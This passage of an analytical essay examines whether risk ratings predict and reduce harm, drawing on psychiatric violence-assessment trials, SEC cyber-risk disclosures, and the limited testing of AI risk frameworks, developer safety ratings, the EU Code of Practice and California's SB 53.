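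Prevention can also make accurate probabilities look wrong. *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008) describes a Swiss trial of a checklist that gives each patient a score from 0 to 12. According to the instructions for nurses, about one in four patients with a score of 10 or more would attack someone during the next shift. If nurses prevent half of those attacks, only one in eight of these patients will attack, and the forecast will look twice as high as it should be.

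### When assessors' warnings make people look harder

Closer monitoring of high-rated systems has the opposite effect, because it can make a useless rating look good. If inspectors find 80% of the harms caused by high-rated systems but only 40% of those caused by low-rated ones, they will record twice as many harms for the high-rated group even when both groups cause the same number.

| Situation | Actual harms (high, low) | Recorded harms (high, low) | Apparent ratio |
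|---|---|---|---|
| Good rating, no response, all harms found | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 2 |
| Good rating, safeguards halve harm in the high group | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 1 |
| Useless rating, closer monitoring of the high group | 15, 15 | 12, 6 | 2 |
| Good rating, safeguards and closer monitoring | 10, 10 | 8, 4 | 2 |

In the last row the two errors cancel out, and the researchers get the right ratio by luck.

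The EU AI Act will create this kind of imbalance. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. Anyone who compares those reports with the known incidents involving exempt systems will probably find more in the high-risk tier, even if the two groups are equally harmful.

Ordinary records can miss a lot of harm. *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry* (Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Dutch outpatient clinics. Case files showed a recent violent or criminal incident for 15% of clients, while 41% of the clients who agreed to an interview reported one. The comparison is rough because only about a quarter of clients gave the final interview, but the gap is large enough that a rating could substantially affect which incidents staff find out about.

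One solution is to choose an outcome that people must record whatever the rating. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (Hvidhjelm, Brandt-Christensen and colleagues, 2022) counted how often staff strapped patients down, because Danish law requires hospitals to report every case, whereas staff often fail to report aggression. But restraint partly measures staff decisions. The Swiss researchers kept aggression as their outcome and searched patients' records for unreported incidents, finding five in 460 patient-days, all minor.

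### Why "it prevented the harm" needs evidence

When high-rated and low-rated systems have 10 harms each, the figures fit both the publisher's explanation that the rating was right and the safeguards halved the harm, and a critic's explanation that the rating was useless and the safeguards did nothing.

Accepting the publisher's explanation without further evidence would make the framework impossible to refute, because the publisher could cite any harm from high-rated systems as evidence that they were dangerous and a lack of harm as evidence that the safeguards had worked. The publisher therefore needs evidence of how much harm those systems would have caused without the safeguards. Several methods can provide this evidence, each depending on assumptions that could be wrong.

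**Researchers should record each system's safeguards with its rating.** Suppose owners added human review to only 60 of the 100 high-rated systems. If 6 of those 60 cause harm and 8 of the other 40 do, the rates are 10% with review and 20% without. Researchers should compare the 20% with the rate for low-rated systems that also lack review. This assumes that the 40 were as dangerous as the 60 were before review. If owners protected their most worrying systems first, the 20% underestimates how often the 100 systems would have caused harm without review.

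Often nobody records what people did in response to an assessment. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* describes a Finnish psychiatric ward that did keep records, and reports that patients' risk scores were not clearly lower the day after medication or a talk with a nurse. That doesn't show that medication fails, since staff may give it to patients who are getting worse.

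**Comparing systems just above and below a cut-off** can show how much harm the safeguards prevent. If a score of 70 triggers the safeguards, systems that score 69 and 71 should be about equally dangerous without them. A harm rate of 18% just below the cut-off and 9% just above it would then suggest that the safeguards halve harm. This assumes that nothing else changes at 70, including how hard inspectors look, and that companies can't manipulate their scores. An unusually large number of systems at 68 and 69 would be a sign that they can. The result applies only to systems near the cut-off, and safeguards might work better or worse for a system that scores 95.

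The method needs many cases. In *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards*, Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues (2016) used a partly random version of it on 15 wards, seven of which introduced a violence checklist. They estimated that the checklist cut the odds of aggression by 45%, but the plausible range was from a 79% reduction to a 43% increase.

**Researchers could make ratings that nobody acts on for a while.** They would then see the original 20 harms against 10. This works only if nobody quietly acts on what they have learned, and if the trial period resembles the years that follow. It also means leaving a suspected danger alone, which is hard to defend if the harm could be severe. Sometimes the law provides such a period. The AI Act's rules for high-risk hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so researchers could rate these tools now and record harm until then. Some companies will already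 be adding safeguards, so researchers would have to record those too.

Without a period like this, a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* reports that the Swiss checklist had an AUC of 0.95 among the patients used to develop it and 0.89 in a second group, when wards tried it in daily practice. The first figure may have been too high because the designers had fitted the checklist to those patients. But nurses may also have acted on high scores in the second group, and any attacks they prevented would have lowered the second figure.

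A regulator could introduce the framework in stages, drawing lots to decide which of its offices start first, and compare those offices with the ones still waiting. This assumes that offices start on schedule and that no other change affects early and late starters differently.

Hvidhjelm and colleagues used this design to study restraint. Eight Danish forensic units began training staff in a structured judgement tool called START at three different times between 2013 and 2016. Staff restrained patients 82% less often in periods when the patients had a recent START assessment. But the researchers compared periods with and without an assessment, rather than periods before and after each unit's assigned start, so the random order no longer protected the comparison from other influences. Units that lost key staff had to stop assessing, and a shortage of experienced staff could itself lead to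 more restraint. The Danish government also ordered hospitals in 2014 to halve the use of restraint, which may have contributed to the fall. The analysis included only 50 patients, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

**One option is to randomise the use of ratings.** Suppose assessors rate 2,000 systems, half of them as high risk, and a coin toss for each system decides whether anyone else sees its rating.

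| | Harms among 500 rated high | Harms among 500 rated low | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating hidden | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Rating used | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the group whose ratings were hidden, high-rated systems caused twice as many harms as low-rated ones, so the ratings predict harm. Comparing total harm in the two groups shows that using the ratings cut harm by a third. This design needs fewer assumptions than the others, but it works only if owners in the hidden group don't copy the other group's safeguards and researchers look equally hard for harm in both.

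People may reasonably object to hiding a warning from someone who could act on it. A regulator that has 308 flagged systems and enough staff for 100 audits can avoid much of this objection by choosing which 100 to audit at random. It could then measure how much harm the audits prevent while still doing as many audits as before.

### Whether ratings predict and whether using them helps

A rating can predict harm without reducing it, for instance if nobody acts on the rating or the safeguards don't work. Using a framework can also reduce harm even if its ratings predict nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. If every company tested its AI products more carefully to avoid the embarrassment of a bad rating, harm could fall even though the ratings didn't distinguish good products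 from bad ones.

Even when harm falls, the rating may account for only part of the reduction. In the opening example, there were enough reviewers for only 100 of the 200 systems. Reviewing the high-rated systems prevented 10 of the 30 harms. If review halves harm in any system, reviewing 100 systems chosen at random would have prevented about 7.5. Using the rating to choose systems therefore prevented about 2.5 more harms than choosing at random.

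Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, question how much the individual dropout scores add where inequality largely determines who drops out, even if the scores are highly accurate and effective help exists. They propose a simpler way to decide who gets help.

### Trials of violence assessment

Psychiatric researchers have tested whether using risk tools reduces harm, but far less often than whether the tools predict it. In *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018) found 12 studies of whether introducing a tool reduced violence or offending, and only three were randomised trials.

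| Trial | Groups compared | Measure | With assessment (before → after) | Without assessment (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss acute wards | 4 wards and 5 wards | Severe incidents per 100 patient-days | 1.33 → 0.78 | 1.12 → 0.95 |
| Rotterdam acute wards | 2 wards and 2 wards | Aggressive incidents per week | 4.9 → 1.7 | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Dutch outpatient clinics | 310 clients and 322 clients | Clients with a recent incident in their file | 21.3% → 18.1% | 21.7% → 12.7% |

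On the Swiss wards, nurses scored each new patient twice a day for three days. A score of 7 or more prompted them to discuss preventive measures from a list, and the researchers recommended a team meeting for a score of 10 or more. Severe incidents fell by 41%, compared with 15% on the wards without the checklist.

Part of that difference may be a return to normal after an unusually violent period. Before the trial, the wards that got the checklist had 0.84 physical attacks per 100 patient-days, and the others had 0.57. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.53. The most severe incidents didn't become less common.

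The Rotterdam trial, described in *Aggression and seclusion on acute psychiatric wards* (2011), tested daily and weekly assessments throughout each patient's stay. The fall in aggression was larger, but the trial had only four wards. Even if the assessments did nothing, there was a one-in-six chance that the two wards that were going to improve most would both be assigned to the assessment group. A few patients could also change the totals, since 13 people had caused all 49 incidents on the assessment wards in the ten weeks before the trial. The nurses who did the assessments also recorded the incidents, so their expectations could have affected the count.

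In the outpatient trial, Troquete and colleagues randomly assigned 58 case managers, with all their clients, to usual care or a new procedure. In the procedure, the manager and client each filled in a version of START, compared their answers and agreed on a treatment plan. At the end, the odds of a violent or criminal incident were 1.46 times as high with the procedure as with usual care (plausible range 0.89 to 2.44). The procedure therefore probably didn't prevent much violence or crime, though the trial doesn't show that it caused any.

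Better detection could explain some of the unfavourable result. Physical violence was equally common, with 20 clients in the START group and 21 in the other. The largest difference was in threatening behaviour, with 27 clients in the START group and 12 in the other. Managers who discuss risk with clients may hear about more threats. However, the client interviews, which didn't depend on what managers knew, also showed no benefit.

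Clients assigned to the trial's new procedure were supposed to have it more than once, but only 65% had it at all, and 23% had it more than once. Counting only the clients who had it didn't change the conclusion. The trial can't separate the effect of START from that of joint planning, which may have shifted attention from preventing violence to improving clients' lives.

The other nine studies in the review by Viljoen and colleagues had no random assignment. Violence or offending fell in two and didn't change overall in six, and results were mixed in one. The reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to say whether the tools reduce violence. A later study of a single ward, Florisse and Delespaul's *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (2020), compared 26 weeks before and after a tool was introduced. It found no benefit, and patients spent on average over ten hours longer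 in seclusion.

One likely reason for the weak results is that staff often don't act on what the tools identify. In seven of the 17 studies that checked, services addressed fewer than half of the problems that a tool had found. Ward staff can respond to a score within minutes, whereas a case manager may not see a client for weeks. Viljoen and colleagues suggest that tools may work better in controlled settings such as wards, but they note that some ward studies found no effect. An AI company that wants its ratings to prevent harm should therefore decide beforehand what action each rating requires, who must take it and by when, then check that it happens.

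### How ratings lose information once they are rewarded

A rating that predicts well may stop doing so once companies gain or lose by it. Cyber risk warnings in US company filings are an example. In October 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance on disclosing these risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that before the guidance, companies that disclosed a cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later. After the guidance, the link was no longer statistically significant.

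According to WilmerHale's *SEC Issues New Guidance on Disclosing Cybersecurity Risks and Incidents* (2011), the guidance recommended that a company include a warning only if cyber risks were among the most significant factors that made investing in it risky. But a company could be sued for leaving out a necessary warning, while an unnecessary one does it little harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were.

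Suppose 200 companies each have a 10% chance of a breach and 800 others each have a 2% chance.

| | Exposed companies that warn | Other companies that warn | Breach rate with a warning | Breach rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guidance | 60% | 10% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| After the guidance | 95% | 90% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The companies are exactly as vulnerable as before, but those with a warning used to face more than twice the risk of those without one and now face only about a quarter more.

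A link that is no longer statistically significant may be weaker rather than gone, and the reporting of breaches may also have changed. Li and colleagues found that the length of a company's warnings was still related to later incidents, so the warnings still carried some information. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, also found that the warnings companies update after a breach are informative. Investors could therefore give more weight to what a company changes in its warnings than to whether it mentions the risk, at least until companies start padding their updates too.

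AI companies usually have an incentive to seek a lower risk rating, because it means fewer duties. If a questionnaire gives credit for testing a system for bias, a company can run one easy test and claim the credit. Its answer is then true but no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

A period when nobody acts on the ratings removes the effect of safeguards, but it also removes the reason to cheat, so it may show how well the framework predicts when companies are unusually honest. Researchers should repeat the test after the ratings have consequences. They could also have outsiders rate a random sample of the same systems each year, with no effect on the companies' duties. If the companies' own risk ratings keep falling while the outsiders' ratings stay the same, the companies have probably learned to get better ratings without making their systems safer.

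## How much testing AI risk frameworks have had

Few of the AI frameworks that governments and companies use have been through any of these tests in public.

| Framework | Agreement between assessors | Test on past cases | Predictions fixed beforehand | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
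| The EU AI Act's tiers | Two small studies | None found | None found | None found |
| Frontier safety frameworks | None found | None found | One developer's forecasts of misbehaviour, but no test of capability thresholds | None found |
| Published scoring schemes, such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Ratings of AI developers | Internal review, but no agreement figure found | None found | None found | None found |

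The evidence comes from public papers, official texts and company documents available by early December 2026. These came from general searches on AI risk assessment, none of which was specifically for tests of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act's tiers. "None found" therefore doesn't mean that none exists, especially for those three. Companies and auditors may also have run unpublished tests.

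The few positive entries in the table are modest. The two studies of the AI Act's tiers found moderate agreement at best. The forecasts of misbehaviour are those OpenAI checked against real use. The table omits the comparison of company filings with AI incidents because that study examined warnings to investors.

NIST's framework was still a draft when Xia and colleagues collected frameworks in November 2022. They judged its effectiveness unclear, and that still seems right. Testing NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would require comparing organisations. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so researchers could compare companies' incident rates before and after certification with those of similar companies that certified later. Comparing certified companies with all others would be less fair, because the most careful companies may apply first.

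### What papers usually mean by validation

Many papers that propose a framework also report validating it, but this rarely means comparing the framework's assessments with later harm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

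Kim and colleagues designed a framework in which an outside assessor interviews the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use an AI system, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor then gives the system one of four overall grades.

Two of the researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents for a private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed 11 people involved in the two projects. They also gave six outside experts a ten-minute presentation and asked them whether the framework seemed sound, usable and effective.

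The exercise helped improve the framework, because the first trial exposed gaps in the interview questions that the researchers filled before the second. It also suggested why the tagging tool had failed, since the tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". But the company had already decommissioned that tool, and explaining a known failure is easier than predicting which of ten current projects will fail.

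Kim and colleagues didn't collect data on how well either system performed, or report whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade. Three of the six experts thought that assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could cause errors, which is a good reason to measure agreement. The researchers call their evidence exploratory and write that testing effectiveness properly would take a randomised study, in which organisations act on the recommendations and researchers check over several years whether those organisations' AI systems improve.

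Other papers validate a framework by building a working prototype. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read news reports of AI incidents and extract details such as the type of system, the hazard and the people at risk. Rules based on the AI Act then assign a risk level to the system in each report. The researchers chose the language model by testing three small ones on 100 hand-labelled news items. This tested how accurately the software reads articles, but not whether its risk levels predict anything.

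The prototype's "probabilities" are shares of news reports. For facial recognition, it gives 33% for "unacceptable" risk, 17% for "high", 17% for "limited" and 33% for "minimal". These figures don't mean that a facial recognition system has a 33% chance of doing unacceptable harm. They could come from as few as six articles. One rule in the prototype issues a warning when the "unacceptable" share is at least 30%, so with six articles, moving one out of the "unacceptable" category would cancel the warning. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of news reports could distort the results.

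A strong correlation with another score can also provide little evidence that a measure works. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank types of AI harm by how unevenly their incidents are spread over a scale of severity. They explain that, on ranked data, their measure and an older one, the Criticality Index, are linear transformations of each other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This guarantees a perfect correlation on such data, but they took a strong correlation between the two as confirmation that their measure works.

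Vei and colleagues also found that the ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels. A ranking needs this stability to be useful, but stability doesn't show that the ranking is right. They could check that by ranking the harms on incidents up to one date and comparing the result with later incidents.

Some authors are more careful about claiming validation. In *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write that their framework "has not yet been validated empirically". It rates software companies from 1 to 5 on how much pressure AI puts on their business and how well they could respond, so it concerns commercial disruption, not harm to the public. But their plan for testing it would suit most risk frameworks. Independent assessors would rate the same companies, and researchers would measure their agreement using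 alpha or kappa, then later check whether highly exposed companies had more trouble with prices, profit margins or access to customers. They would also vary the thresholds and weights to see how much the scores change.

The framework's measure of agreement shows why such tests are needed. It is 1 minus half the average distance between the assessors' scores and their median, with no correction for chance. Three assessors who chose scores from 1 to 5 at random would get 0.60 on average. The framework treats 0.50 to 0.75 as "medium" confidence if the evidence behind the scores is good enough, so random scores could be rated "medium" confidence. Using alpha or kappa would prevent this.

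### Ratings of AI developers

Several organisations rate AI developers rather than AI systems. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%, and the criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

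| Company | Overall score | Risk governance | Average of the other three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% |
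| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 8% |

The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so better frameworks are possible.

One researcher initially scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. Their account of the method gives no figure for how much they agreed before those revisions, so it doesn't show how closely a new team using the same criteria would match the published scores.

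Small differences in judgement could change the order. Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. If a new assessor raised Google DeepMind's rating on three criteria of average weight from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%), its total would rise by about 1.2 points, which would probably put it ahead. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about such cases.

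The overall order also depends partly on the decision to weight the four areas equally. Without governance, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The rank correlation between the companies' governance scores and their averages in the other three areas is about 0.50, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. With only 12 companies, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The correlation doesn't measure agreement between assessors, because the areas cover different subjects.

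SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, and there is no evidence that it affected the scores. But a working relationship can bias even honest assessors, as it did the forensic experts, so it would make sense for outsiders to score G42's framework again.

Two other ratings reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on safety, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues report these two ratings only for these two companies, and with two companies a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1. It is −1 here, but this depends on SaferAI scoring Meta just one point above Google DeepMind. A useful correlation would need the scores of every company that all three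 organisations rated.

Stelling and colleagues reply that the ratings complement each other because they measure different things. SaferAI scored only what companies promise in their frameworks. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated". The other two ratings also consider safety research and the documents companies publish with their models.

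This explanation is plausible, and it means that the ratings can disagree without any of them being wrong. It also means that none of them measures a developer's overall safety, and that agreement between them wouldn't confirm any of them. To separate differences in what the ratings measure from differences in judgement, a second team would have to apply SaferAI's own criteria. SaferAI has made that fairly easy by publishing its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores. Outsiders could pick 100 of those scores at random, read the relevant parts of the companies' frameworks, and assign their own scores before looking at SaferAI's.

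The scores also measure promises rather than results. A company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also earn credit for a commitment it later broke. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

They suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody appears to have tested that assumption. Comparing the scores with incident rates would be difficult, because with 12 companies a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.59 for researchers to be reasonably confident that it wasn't chance. It would be more practical to compare the scores with how well companies keep their promises. Each company makes many promises,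 and researchers could check whether companies with higher scores are more likely to publish the evaluations they promised, and on time.

### Why there has been so little testing

AI systems and risk frameworks both change quickly, so a developer could replace a framework before a long test of it is finished. Ziosi and colleagues write that rapid technological change has left frontier AI without a stable scientific consensus. SaferAI's study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

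There are also few recorded outcomes for the harms that worry people most, such as an epidemic caused with the help of AI. For more common harms, though, the public databases already hold enough incidents to start testing whether higher tiers are associated with more harm.

Private data is a third obstacle. Kim and colleagues note that outsiders often can't see an AI system's outcomes unless the law requires access. An auditor who can't see how many applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejected can't check the tool's rating. This explains why outsiders run few tests, but developers have the data and so lack this excuse. OpenAI, for example, has tested its own forecasts by comparing them with real conversations.

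Incentives probably discourage testing as well. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The developers' reporting on matters such as bias and environmental costs was sparse and often superficial. In interviews, developers said this reporting had low priority unless it helped them sell a product or comply with a rule. This evidence is indirect, because the study concerned evaluations of models rather than tests of frameworks, but publishers of frameworks face a similar choice. If companies already use a framework, its publisher may gain little from a good result and could be embarrassed by a bad one.

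The shortage of agreement studies is the best evidence that incentives matter. Researchers can measure agreement between assessors without records of harm, access to users' data or years of waiting. The study of the draft AI Act needed only 16 people and eight short case descriptions. Technical obstacles can explain why nobody has shown that frontier safety frameworks prevent catastrophes, but they can't explain why it is so hard to find a study in which two assessors apply the same framework to the same model.

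### Whether the law requires proof

A regulator could change those incentives by requiring evidence that an assessment method works, as bank regulators do. The main rules for advanced AI models require assessments, but they require much less evidence that the assessments are accurate.

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to adopt a framework, estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and decide whether the risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market. The estimates can be purely verbal. The Code's examples include "moderate" as a risk score and "probability: unlikely" as part of a risk matrix, and both are too vague to check against events.

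Other parts of the Code come closer to a real test.

- Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.
- When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for uncertainty. One example in the Code is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
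- They must tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.
- At least once a year after a model goes on the market, they must review whether the framework is still appropriate and whether they have followed it. A serious incident or near-miss can require an earlier review.

A company can take the historical accuracy of assessments into account only if somebody has measured it. But the provisions on frameworks, risk estimates and acceptance don't explicitly require companies to compare earlier ratings with what happened. An appendix contains separate requirements for model evaluations, but a sound measurement of what a model can do doesn't show whether a threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones.

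CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's minimum standard for managing risk "goes far beyond current industry practices".

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but these provisions don't require evidence that the thresholds predict harm. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

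A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably rated a dangerous model as safe would not break that rule. This exception is sensible, because punishing every wrong forecast would discourage developers from making any. But it leaves them with little legal reason to find out how often their forecasts are wrong.

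California's SB 53 will produce some of the data for a test. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. But the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised annual totals, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident to the rating of the model involved. The office could make the comparison itself, because it will know which developer reported each incident.

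The EU's AI Office could start sooner, because companies that follow the Code must send it their unredacted frameworks, including estimates of when their models will reach higher risk tiers. Signatories have discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. If the AI Office kept every dated estimate and published how accurate they were once the dates had passed, it would have a prospective test without any new law. The test would show whether companies can predict their models' capabilities, but not whether they can predict how much harm the models will cause.
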